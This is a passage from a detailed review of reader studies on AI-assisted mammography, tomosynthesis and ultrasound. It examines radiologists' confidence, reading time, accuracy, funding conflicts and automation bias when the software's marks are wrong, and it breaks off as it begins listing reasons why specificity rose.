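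The 83% figure probably mixes several reasons, because the list had no option for "the AI agreed with me" or "I looked again and was surer". A resident who felt either of those things had to choose between trust and "other". The paper treats the figure as a possible sign of passive reassurance, but these residents had kept their first judgement, so they could hardly have trusted the AI *over* it.

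### What the second look may explain

The Craiova residents might have become more confident without the software. They were seeing the images for the second time, with four more weeks of training, which is a lot for someone with a few months' experience. The study did not control for either effect. If a comparison group had reread the images without AI and become more confident in 12% of readings, the software would account for less than 5 points of the 16.7% of readings in which confidence rose. The real figure for such a group is unknown, so the software's contribution can't be calculated.

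Showing the residents their own first answers could also raise their confidence for reasons unrelated to AI. A resident who looks again, reaches grade 2 and sees that she chose grade 2 last month has good reason to feel surer. Seeing the old answer can also discourage residents from changing it. The researchers point out that the share of grades that changed, 9.7%, may be lower than it would be if residents read afresh with the software. Showing the old answers defeats much of the purpose of the four-week washout.

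The results broken down by software output give some idea of which changes the software caused. The last column is all the readings that changed minus those with a new grade.

| Software output | Readings | Grade raised | Grade lowered | Same grade, new confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 | 200 (14%) |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 | 13 (19%) |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 | 55 (15%) |
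| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 | 57 (17%) |

Residents mostly changed their grades in the direction of the software's output. After a "high suspicion" output, they raised 63 grades and lowered three, and after "no findings" they lowered 67 and raised 12. Taking a second look might explain some of these changes, since residents may notice for themselves an obvious tumour that they had missed and the software also flagged, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

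Changes in confidence alone show no such pattern, occurring in 14% to 19% of readings whatever the software's output. This would be expected if the changes came mostly from rereading, but also if the residents found any output from the software reassuring. So the evidence that the software changed the residents' grades is stronger than the evidence that it changed their confidence, even though the rise in confidence is larger and statistically firmer.

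### Other recent measurements

In *OncoVision*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested software that outlines suspicious regions and drafts a structured report. Six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, described 100 mammographic cases under ten headings, such as mass shape, breast density and BI-RADS grade. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1, then repeated the task with the software's help.

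| Readers | Mean confidence without AI | Mean confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors (1–5 years after residency) | 0.75–0.79 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Seniors (8–10 years) | 0.88 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Experts (15–25 years) | 0.93–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 |

Prompts raised juniors' confidence most and hardly changed experts', partly because experts were already near the top of the scale. The software's average confidence score was 0.87, close to the juniors' confidence with prompts. The web application prints confidence scores in its reports, so the juniors may have partly based their own confidence on them.

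This study is weaker evidence about prompts than the Craiova study. It left no gap between the two readings and did not control for the effect of a second look, and its statistical tests were one-tailed, so they looked for a change in one direction only. The confidence scores are averages over ten headings, of which only the BI-RADS grade bears directly on whether to act, so they mostly measure how sure the readers were of their descriptions. The juniors took about 40 minutes per case without AI, which is very different from screening.

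AI does not necessarily raise a reader's confidence. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), a junior and a senior reader scored their confidence in possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. Neither reader's scores differed significantly between the two conditions. The study is weak evidence about mammography because it had only two readers and examined a different organ, but confidence may depend on the task and the person.

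Larger reader studies often don't measure confidence. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) had 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI marks, and asked only for "recall" or "no recall", as in routine screening. This suits a study of accuracy, but the answers don't show whether any of the radiologists became more confident, though the study had more than four times as many of them as OncoVision.

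### When the software agrees, disagrees or marks nothing

An average change in confidence combines three very different situations. The AI may mark a spot that already worried the radiologist, mark one the radiologist had passed over or dismissed, or mark nothing, which is by far the most common situation in screening.

Agreement with the software should make a radiologist more confident, but how much depends on whether the two opinions are independent. If overlapping tissue looks like a tumour to both, their agreement is weak evidence of cancer. No study described here shows how much confidence rises when a mark confirms a suspicion. In Craiova, residents kept their grade but changed their confidence in 112 readings with a medium- or high-suspicion output. These presumably include readings where the resident already suspected cancer and others where the resident had graded the breast as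 benign and stood by it, but the paper does not report them separately.

When the AI disagrees with radiologists, it can lower their confidence or change their answer. Disagreement may explain some of the 21 drops in confidence in Tchou's study, in which radiologists nearly always kept their decision. Radiologists seem more likely to change their answer when they are less confident. The Craiova residents changed the grade in 27% of readings to which they had first given a confidence of 2, and in only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. Their confidence scores show the same pattern, but partly because a score of 5 can't go any higher.

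Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested disagreement more directly by showing radiologists BI-RADS grades that supposedly came from an AI. All ten grades in a training set were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own grading skill a median of 2. A reader with those opinions has little reason to resist a wrong suggestion. The ten correct examples may have raised the AI's rating, and a clinic could create the same effect by introducing new software with a demonstration of its successes. These are general ratings, so they don't show how sure the readers were on the cases where the AI misled them.

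AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists followed deliberately altered AI grades in about a third of cases. This article, too, does not report how sure the radiologists were of their answers.

Radiologists can also give software too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists in a large European screening trial recalled women less often after a flag from AI than after a flag from a colleague. The researchers warned that this could reduce the number of cancers found. The result concerns reliance on the software and doesn't show how confident radiologists were when they dismissed its flags.

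The absence of a mark seems to reassure people. In Craiova, 200 of the 325 readings in which only the confidence score changed followed an output of "no findings". Confidence fell in only 57 readings across the whole study, so it must have risen in at least 143 of those 200. Some of this reassurance had no basis, because the software had not analysed the tomosynthesis slices and so could not detect a tumour visible only on them.

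In the Dutch screening programme, a decision not to recall is already right 99.7% of the time, so on average the absence of a mark can justify only a tiny increase in certainty. It can justify a larger increase when the reader is hesitating over something, but wrong reassurance would also do the most harm in those cases. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found that ten British readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the software had left unmarked. Misplaced confidence may be part of the reason, though the abstract reports only decisions and eye movements.

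### Confidence compared with correctness

None of these breast studies reports how often the confident answers were right, so none can show whether prompts improve or worsen calibration. The Craiova study comes closest, because the residents' grades can be compared with a reference grade that two experienced breast radiologists agreed on for every breast. After the second session, 250 more readings had a confidence of 4 or 5, but only about 22 more matched the reference grade exactly. Of the 216 grades that residents changed, 131 moved closer to the reference grade and 80 moved further away.

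On those numbers, confidence grew much faster than accuracy, but whether the residents became overconfident depends on what counts as a right answer. Before they had the software, they gave 70% of their readings high confidence and matched the experts' exact grade in 47%, which suggests that they were already too sure. But much of the mismatch may be between neighbouring grades such as 1 and 2, which have the same consequence for the woman. Whether a breast deserved a grade of 4 or higher matters more, and on that question the residents agreed with the experts in 91% of readings. By that standard they had been too cautious, and some of the extra confidence was justified. With the software, this agreement rose only to 92%, or about 31 more readings. The experts' grade is also an opinion, and the study did not check it against biopsies.

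In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, the dental study, AI made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right, at least for students and general dentists. The same may have happened in OncoVision, where the standard deviation of the juniors' confidence scores fell from about 0.07 to 0.02 with AI. When nearly every answer gets a score of about 0.9, the scores can't do much to identify the doubtful ones, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test this by comparing the scores with the correctness of the answers.

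The Craiova researchers could test calibration with the readings they already have. Their data include a confidence score and an expert grade for every breast in both sessions, so they could count how many of the highly confident grades were right in each session, then repeat the count for the breasts in which the software found nothing. Without a comparison group, the cause of any change would still be uncertain.

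The task is much harder in ordinary screening because mistakes are so rare. At the Dutch rate of 25 missed cancers for every 9,771 women not recalled, researchers would need confidence scores for about 39,000 decisions not to recall to include 100 wrong ones. They would need far fewer with a test set that had extra cancers, but the extra cancers would probably change how sure readers feel when they see no mark.

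## Reading time and accuracy in controlled reader studies

A prompt saves time if it spares the reader more searching than it adds in checking. As a formula:

time with prompts = time without prompts − search avoided + (number of marks × time to check each mark)

A prompt adds checking time only if it marks a spot the reader would otherwise have passed over, because readers examine suspicious spots anyway. Second-read prompts appear after the reader has finished searching, so they can only add time, as they did in Tchou's 2010 study. Concurrent prompts can shorten or lengthen a reading, depending on how much searching they can save.

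### Four flat images and a stack of slices

*How long does it take to read a mammogram?* (Partridge, Darker and colleagues, 2024) timed 48 readers in a British trial of tomosynthesis screening. The readers noted when they started and finished each batch, and the researchers subtracted breaks and divided the remaining time by the number of women. Reading took an average of 59 seconds for a 2D mammogram and 125 seconds for a tomosynthesis examination, which always included a 2D mammogram or a synthesized 2D image.

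Suppose that a reader spends 20 seconds of each reading looking at earlier images and recording the decision, and the rest searching. Suppose also that prompts let the reader skip a fifth of the search, and that each examination has one extra mark, which takes 8 seconds to check. These numbers are invented, except for the two totals, which come from the trial.

| Seconds per examination | Flat mammogram | Slice stack |
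|---|---|---|
| Time without prompts | 59 | 125 |
| of which search | 39 | 105 |
| Search avoided (one-fifth) | −8 | −21 |
| Checking one mark | +8 | +8 |
| Time with prompts | 59 | 112 |

The prompts save no reading time on 2D mammograms and 13 seconds, or about 10%, on tomosynthesis stacks. To make up for the time the prompts add, readers would have to skip about 21% of their search on 2D mammograms but only 8% on tomosynthesis stacks.

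Marks can save more searching in a tomosynthesis stack than in a flat mammogram because the stack has far more images. A breast compressed to 60 mm gives about 60 slices of 1 mm in each view, or 240 in the four views, and the reader has to scroll through them. An earlier tomosynthesis examination for comparison can bring the total above 400, according to Richard Benedikt, a radiologist interviewed in AJR InBrief's *Concurrent Computer-Aided Detection Improves Reading Time of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2018). A mark can take the reader straight to the right slice. The four images of a flat mammogram fit on the display together, so a mark saves little scrolling.

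The formula counts all skipped search as a gain, even if the skipped part contained a cancer that the software had not marked.

### Five tomosynthesis studies from 2018 to 2024

In five studies published between 2018 and 2024, radiologists read the same tomosynthesis examinations with and without concurrent prompts. Prompts shortened reading time in all five studies and improved accuracy in three.

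The two earliest studies found shorter reading times but no gain in accuracy. Benedikt and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 240 cases, and AJR InBrief reports that prompts cut reading time by 29.2% without changing performance. Their software detected only soft-tissue densities. In South Korea, a team led by Eun Young Chae tested four radiologists on 100 cases, 70 of them with cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%* (2018) reports that the average time fell from 72 to 62 seconds, while the AUC was nearly the same, at 0.776 before and 0.778 after. Four readers are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy.

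The first version of the 2019 review of CAD by Masud and colleagues reversed Benedikt's result, stating that concurrent CAD "increased the reading time by 29.2%". Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Correction*, replaced "increased" with "reduced" that August. The mistake was plausible because older CAD had lengthened reading, and it remains in early copies of the review.

Conant, Toledano and colleagues (2019) reported the largest effects, in *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their 24 radiologists read 260 cases, 65 of them with cancer. The software outlined suspicious lesions on the slices and scored each one from 0 to 100. With these prompts, reading time fell from 64.1 to 30.4 seconds and the AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.852. The average reader found about five more of the 65 cancers and recalled about 14 fewer of the 195 women without cancer.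 Because both figures improved, the prompts helped readers tell which women had cancer, rather than only changing how readily they recalled women.

van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, tested an older version of Transpara (1.6.0) with 18 radiologists and 240 cases. Time fell from 41 to 36 seconds, and the AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863. Sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%, with no significant change in specificity. Park, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis on Breast Cancer Detection*, had 15 radiologists read examinations from 258 women. Time fell from 54.4 to 48.5 seconds, and the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

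### Why the savings range from 5 to 34 seconds

Much of the difference in time saved comes from how fast the radiologists read without AI. Van Winkel and colleagues point out that Conant's readers took far longer than theirs when unaided, but that readers in both studies needed about 30 seconds when they had both AI and a synthesized image.

The readers also seem to have scrolled much less. At the setting Conant and colleagues chose, the software flagged 59% of the examinations without cancer, so readers often had a false mark to check. By the formula above, their search time must have fallen by at least 34 seconds per examination, and by more if checking the marks took any time. The readers knew they were being timed, which may have encouraged them to rely on the software.

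The workstation also affects how much time readers save. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, nine readers could click a mark on a synthesized image to jump to the matching slice, and their reading time fell by 19%, from 39 to 32 seconds. The other nine saw the marks only within the slices, and their time fell by 4%, from 42 to 40 seconds. Different people used each version, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers, but the formula predicts such a gap if much of the saving comes from finding the right slice.

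The examination score also saved time. Readers with the clickable image saved the most time, about 30%, on examinations with the lowest scores. One healthy woman's examination scored 1 out of 10, and 17 of the 18 radiologists read it faster with AI, in 19 seconds on average instead of 36. Because most women in real screening are healthy, van Winkel and colleagues estimate that the clickable version would save about 20% of reading time there. Most of that would come from readers stopping sooner when the software found little.

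The effect of AI on reading time varied widely between readers. Twelve of van Winkel's 18 radiologists read faster with AI. The six who were fastest without AI, at 19 to 27 seconds, averaged 23 seconds with and without it, while the twelve slower readers went from an average of 51 seconds to 44. Someone who already reads in 20 seconds spends little time searching that AI could save. The published confidence interval for the average saving is 8% to 13%. If the 18 are treated as a sample of radiologists in general, their individual times give a much wider interval, from about 2% to 21%.

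Schiaffino and colleagues quote savings of 23% to 29% in their recommendations for European radiologists, and the upper figure matches Benedikt's. Tomosynthesis would need a much larger saving to become as quick to read as 2D mammography. In the British trial, reading time would have to fall by 53%, a reduction only Conant's readers achieved. Practice alone also shortens reading time. Partridge and colleagues found that tomosynthesis reading time fell from 2.15 minutes in a reader's first three months of screening with it to 1.78 minutes in months seven to nine. This 22-second reduction is larger than prompts achieved in four of the five studies, assuming Benedikt's readers took about a minute per case (the summary gives no figure in seconds).

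### Did accuracy really improve?

Like the readers in the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, Conant's readers had no earlier mammograms to compare and saw far more cancers than in real screening. Without AI, they recalled 38% of the women who did not have cancer, which left a lot of room to improve.

A 2025 test of MammoScreen 3 gave both the software and the 25 American radiologists an earlier examination for every woman. The radiologists read 240 examinations, 90 of them from women with cancer. With the software, their average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.87, and all 25 improved. The lack of earlier images in the other studies therefore can't explain the whole benefit they found, although this test still had a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would.

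It is less clear whether radiologists using software do better than the software alone. In van Winkel and colleagues' study, radiologists using the software did best, with an AUC of 0.863, against 0.840 for the software alone and 0.833 for radiologists without it. In Park's study, the software alone scored 0.93 and radiologists using it scored 0.92. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study* reports a specificity of 89.6% for the software alone and 79.6% for radiologists using it. The radiologists found 87.7% of cancers, against 84.6% for the software, but raised about twice as many false alarms.

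Some readers may have lost accuracy by reading faster. Only two of Conant's 24 radiologists had a lower AUC with AI. One's AUC fell by 0.004 with a saving of 90 seconds per case, the most of any reader, and the other's fell by 0.014 with a saving of 66 seconds. In van Winkel's study, AUC fell for two radiologists, and the one with the larger drop, 0.023, went from 24 seconds to 15. All of these drops are small enough to be chance, but they are still worth a manager's attention, because an average gain for the group does not protect the women whose images go to a reader who has sped up too much.

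### When the clock includes the report

The MammoScreen 3 test timed each case from when the radiologist opened it until they approved the report. The software filled in the breast density and the type and position of the main finding, and the radiologist could change any of these entries. Some of the time saved therefore came from typing less, which the formula for search and marks does not include.

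The headline saving of 24% comes from the second of two sessions:

| Mean seconds per case | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 94.9 | 83.7 | 12% |
| Second session | 92.6 | 70.6 | 24% |
| Both sessions | 93.8 | 77.2 | 18% |

Each radiologist read half the cases with AI and half without in each session. Readings with AI got faster between sessions while unaided readings barely changed, so the radiologists were probably learning to use the software rather than remembering the cases or the test. A clinic might therefore save little time in the first weeks and more later, and a trial that stops after a few weeks could underestimate the benefit. Two sessions can't show where the saving levels off.

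The 25 radiologists also rated their fatigue. Reading with AI was less tiring than their usual work for 79% of them, and reading without it was more tiring than usual for 92%. These ratings are weaker evidence than the timings because the readers knew which condition they were rating, and because many American radiologists normally use older CAD, so reading unaided took away a tool they were used to. Nobody measured whether less tired radiologists made fewer mistakes.

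### Flat mammograms give mixed results

On 2D mammograms, the effect of AI on reading time ranges from a 14% increase to a 51% decrease. The increase comes from the earlier study that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues contrasted with their own. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography* reports that 14 radiologists using the first version of MammoScreen had higher sensitivity, with no loss of specificity and no change in overall reading time.

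*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a Chinese study, reported the 51% cut in reading time. With AI, the median time fell from 215 to 106 seconds and sensitivity rose. Even then, these radiologists took almost twice as long as British readers take without AI. Because they read slowly without AI, they had more time to save than readers in a busy screening programme would.

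*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which six radiologists assigned BI-RADS grades to 500 cases with and without the output of its software, VersaMammo. With the software, average reading time across the three experience levels fell from about 50 to 30 seconds. Software that helps with the grade can shorten the decision as well as the search, so the formula may underestimate the time it saves on a flat mammogram. The result is weaker evidence about marks that only show a location.

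Older CAD has also shortened reading time on two-dimensional images. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014) gave 20 radiologists and residents 100 cases, some with ImageChecker marks. With the marks, the time for 100 cases fell from 127 to 104 minutes, or from about 76 to 63 seconds each, and accuracy did not change significantly. But each set of images mixed cases with and without marks, and the methods section does not explain how the researchers measured the two times separately.

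Accuracy on 2D mammograms has improved more consistently in recent tests. In Brancato and colleagues' study, the sensitivity of 26 Italian radiologists rose from 69.2% to 84.5% with AI, and their specificity went from 90.8% to 91.8%. They always did the AI session second, at least 15 days after the first, so practice or memory may explain part of the improvement. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025) also reports a gain among 12 radiologists in an eye-tracking study.

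### Automated ultrasound and lung CT

Automated breast ultrasound, which some clinics offer to women with dense breasts, produces an even larger stack of images. A machine sweeps a wide probe across the breast and stores volumes of 318 slices each. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, van Zelst, Tan and colleagues (2018) had seven radiologists and a gynaecologist read 120 examinations of one breast each, with about three volumes, or nearly 1,000 slices, per examination. Thirty of the breasts had cancer, and 20 of those cancers did not show on a mammogram.

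Mean reading time fell 16%, from 158 to 133 seconds. Sensitivity stayed at 84%, and specificity rose from 67% to 71%, which could be due to chance. The protocol required readers to check every mark first and then scan every volume, so they could not skip much, though the formula might predict a larger time reduction with so many slices. The software also produced about one false mark per volume, or three per breast.

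The software's marks led readers to some cancers that they then dismissed. Readers placed a marker on a cancer but graded it benign 11 times with the software and five times without it.

Low-dose CT, which is used to screen people at high risk of lung cancer, also produces a stack of slices, so the formula predicts that prompts should save search time there. But lung readers also measure nodules and compare them with an earlier scan, and a mark that only gives the location does not shorten that work. A lung programme therefore can't use the breast results to estimate how many seconds it would save. It would need to time readers on its own scans, with the measurements included.

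### The results side by side

| Study | Images | Readers and cases | Seconds without and with prompts | Faster? | More accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedikt, in AJR InBrief | Tomosynthesis | 20, 240 | 29.2% less | Yes | No |
| Chae, in AuntMinnieEurope | Tomosynthesis | 4, 100 | 72, 62 | Yes | No |
| Conant and colleagues | Tomosynthesis | 24, 260 | 64, 30 | Yes | Yes |
| van Winkel and colleagues | Tomosynthesis | 18, 240 | 41, 36 | Yes | Yes |
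| Park and colleagues | Tomosynthesis | 15, 258 | 54, 49 | Yes | Yes |
| MammoScreen 3 test | Tomosynthesis and 2D | 25, 240 | 94, 77 | Yes | Yes |
| van Zelst and colleagues | Ultrasound | 8, 120 | 158, 133 | Yes | No |
| Jung and colleagues | Flat | 20, 100 | 76, 63 | Yes, but unclear timing | No |
| First MammoScreen, in AuntMinnie | Flat | 14 readers | No overall change | No | Yes |
| *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* | Flat | Chinese radiologists | 215, 106 (medians) | Yes | Yes |
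| Huang and colleagues | Flat | 6, 500 | 50, 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Flat | 3, 758 | 21, 13 | Yes | Mixed: fewer false alarms, fewer cancers found |
| Brancato and colleagues | Flat | 26, 150 | Not timed | – | Yes |

The four studies marked "no" for accuracy, meaning they found no significant improvement, all appeared in 2018 or earlier. Better software is the most likely reason that later studies found a gain, but the number of readers also matters, since Chae had only four and van Zelst eight.

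AI shortened reading time in every tomosynthesis row, whatever the product. The direction of its effect was less consistent on flat mammograms, and the fastest readers, in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, always had AI in the second session.

### Do less experienced readers gain more?

Six of the studies allow a comparison between more and less experienced readers, though they define experience differently. In van Winkel and MammoScreen 3, the experienced readers were breast specialists. In Huang, they had more than ten years' experience, and the juniors had one to five. Jung compared breast radiologists with residents. The van Zelst figures compare the five readers who had at least five years' experience with automated ultrasound to the three who had none.

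| Study | Accuracy change, less experienced | Accuracy change, more experienced | Seconds saved, less experienced | Seconds saved, more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Winkel and colleagues | AUC +0.038 | AUC +0.020 | 4 | 6 |
| MammoScreen 3 test | AUC +0.10 | AUC +0.07 | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Grading score +16 points | Grading score +4 points | 28 | 28 |
| Chae, in AuntMinnieEurope | – | – | 9 | 11 |
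| Jung and colleagues | Sensitivity +3 points | Sensitivity +3 points | 15 | 10 |
| van Zelst and colleagues | Sensitivity +7 points | Sensitivity −3 points | 38 | 18 |

Accuracy usually improves more among less experienced readers. Huang's study scored grading by macro-F1, which measures how well a reader's grades match the reference and gives every grade equal weight. Juniors' scores rose from 36.5% to 52.5% with AI, above the 51.1% scored by seniors working without it. Breast specialists also improved in the MammoScreen 3 test, by about two-thirds as much as general radiologists.

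Time savings follow no such pattern. Experienced readers saved slightly more time than less experienced readers in two studies and less in two others, and Huang's junior and senior readers saved the same amount. Some basic training may help readers use the marks, since Jung's residents with at least a month of breast training cut their reading time by about 24%, compared with 9% for those with none. The residents' specificity also fell from 73% to 70%, so they may have accepted some false marks that the specialists rejected.

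Experience with one type of image may matter more than years in the job. All three readers who were new to automated ultrasound found two more of the 30 cancers with the software, even though one of them had 20 years of experience in breast imaging. But three readers are far too few to settle the question, and the MammoScreen 3 study had only five general radiologists. None of the six studies was large enough to measure the difference between the groups precisely.

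Brancato and colleagues instead grouped their radiologists by unaided sensitivity. Those below the median improved from 56.7% to 79.7% with the software. If the two halves were equal in size, the upper half went from about 82% to 89%. Part of this contrast would appear even if the software did nothing, because a radiologist who has a bad first session is more likely to land in the lower half and will probably do better next time. With 30 cancers in the test, finding one more raises a reader's sensitivity by more than three points. Sorting readers by training, as the other studies did, avoids this problem because training doesn't depend on test results.

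### Who paid for the studies

Every tomosynthesis result in the table comes from people with a stake in the software. The manufacturer iCAD funded the study by Conant and colleagues. Four of its seven authors worked for iCAD, two were iCAD consultants, and one worked for Intrinsic Imaging, which ran the study. Benedikt also worked for Intrinsic Imaging and tested an iCAD product. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, employed some of van Winkel's co-authors. In the study by Park and colleagues, five of the six authors worked for Lunit. Therapixel sponsored the MammoScreen 3 test and employed four of its six authors. Chae's team had developed its own software.

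The same is true of some other studies. A Therapixel employee led the test of the first MammoScreen, and Huang and colleagues built VersaMammo themselves. The ultrasound researchers' employers included MeVis Medical Solutions, which developed the workstation. Brancato and colleagues, who work at Italian and Swiss hospitals and institutes, are an exception. They tested a Lunit product and found one of the largest gains in sensitivity.

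A company that funds a study can influence the choice of cases, the threshold for marks and the display that readers get without AI, and each of these can enlarge the apparent benefit. The time saving is more sensitive to these choices than its consistency suggests, because it depends so much on how slowly people read without AI. A company also has little reason to publish a test in which its product slowed radiologists down. Company funding does not make the measurements wrong, however. Conant's study, for example, named its main outcomes in advance and randomised the reading order for each radiologist.

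Comparing several products on the same images would remove some of these problems. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes a plan to do this. The researchers will first run several commercial products on images from the trial's first screening round. Every product whose AUC is within 0.05 of the best will go on to a reading test, in which ten screening radiologists will read 200 tomosynthesis examinations and the researchers will compare reading times. The radiologists will also rate how easy each product is to use, and these ratings will decide between products that are otherwise too close to separate. Under an agreement with the vendors, the researchers will not name the products, so the results may show buyers how much the products differ but not which one to choose.

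## What happens when the prompt is wrong

Reader studies average accuracy over all their cases, and the software usually gets most of them right. Readers can therefore improve on average while doing worse on the cases the software gets wrong.

Software can mark normal tissue or leave a cancer unmarked. A reader who accepts a mark on normal tissue without checking it makes a commission error and recalls a healthy woman unnecessarily. A reader who overlooks a visible cancer because the software did not mark it makes an omission error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard terms. Both errors are forms of automation bias, which means following a machine's output against evidence the person could have seen.

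### Why a missing mark is hard to notice

Applying Transpara's strictest tested threshold (80.8% of cancers located, 97% specificity) to the 10,000 women in the Dutch table gives a rough idea of how often each error would come up:

| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 78 | 297 |
| Not marked | 19 | 9,606 |

The real number of unmarked cancers would probably be higher, because some of the 97 cancers did not show on the mammogram at all.

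Readers would see almost four false marks for every correct one, so they would get practice at rejecting marks. A false mark also gives them something to check, and if they accept it by mistake, follow-up tests reveal the error within weeks. But the unmarked cancers are mixed in with thousands of unmarked normal examinations, at a rate of about one in 500, and nothing draws attention to them. If a reader misses one, it may not be found for two years.

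A reader can reasonably relax a little when the software makes no mark, because about one in 100 women in the table has cancer but only one in 500 of those without a mark does. This reliance becomes automation bias when the reader passes over a visible cancer because the software did not mark it.

Researchers study these errors by collecting unmarked cancers in a test set or by showing readers deliberately wrong output. Some also record eye movements to find out whether readers who miss an unmarked cancer ever looked at it.

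### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a typical eye tracker, which sits in front of the screen. Two infrared lights illuminate the reader's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and a computer calculates where on the screen the reader is looking.

A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends inside a region, such as the outline of a tumour. Coverage is the share of the breast within a set distance of at least one fixation. Researchers choose that distance themselves, so coverage figures from different studies are not comparable. A radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle, for example, is about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

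The device records where a radiologist's eyes point, which is not always what the radiologist notices. For example, a radiologist can notice a large mass at the edge of their vision.

### A narrower search with better results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer, with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the software had no effect.

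| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

The average radiologist found about four more of the 75 cancers with AI. Radiologists looked at the lesions just as soon without the AI's marks, within about four seconds either way, but spent a second longer on them with the marks. So the marks probably helped more with judging a spot than with finding it.

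The radiologists also looked at about one-seventh less of the breast in almost the same total time. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the cancer is in a marked region. If the cancer is elsewhere, the reader has given less attention to the area that contains it.

Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them read clearly normal cases faster, while high scores prompted a second look. Gommers also thought the risk from wrong output was relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. But AI that accurate still misses cancers, and radiologists need to keep finding the ones it misses.

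### Fourteen cancers without a mark

A team at the University of Nottingham tested that directly, in the study by Taib and colleagues that appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit, which displayed a mark on any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them:

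| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 26 (cancer marked) | 14 (cancer not marked) |
| Women without cancer | 6 (no marks) | 14 (normal tissue marked) |

On the 14 cancers that the software had not marked, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The typical reader found ten of these cancers without AI and only five or six with it. On the 14 healthy women whose images the software had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader correctly cleared three of these women without AI and five or six with it.

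Eye movements changed much less than decisions. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the falsely marked normal cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the unmarked cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that readers searched with less effort when the software failed to highlight the right area, and missed lesions as a result.

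That may be only part of the explanation. In a 30-second reading, the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means 13 fixations instead of 14. The lost fixation may often have been the one that would have landed on the cancer, but the change seems small to account for four or five missed cancers out of 14. Readers may also have looked at the cancer, seen that it had no mark, and decided that it was harmless. Dwell time on each missed cancer could separate the two explanations. Asking readers to search the whole breast more thoroughly would help only if they were failing to look at the cancers.

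AuntMinnie reports that the study's median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Marks probably add some checking time, as the formula for search and marks predicts. But examinations with many marks also tend to contain more suspicious tissue, and readers would have spent longer on some of them anyway. Only a comparison with unaided times for the same examinations could show how much of the nine-second difference came from the marks.

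### Why specificity rose where the software was wrong

Readers recalled fewer healthy women, although false marks would have led them to recall more if they had simply followed the marks. There are at least three possible reasons for the decrease.

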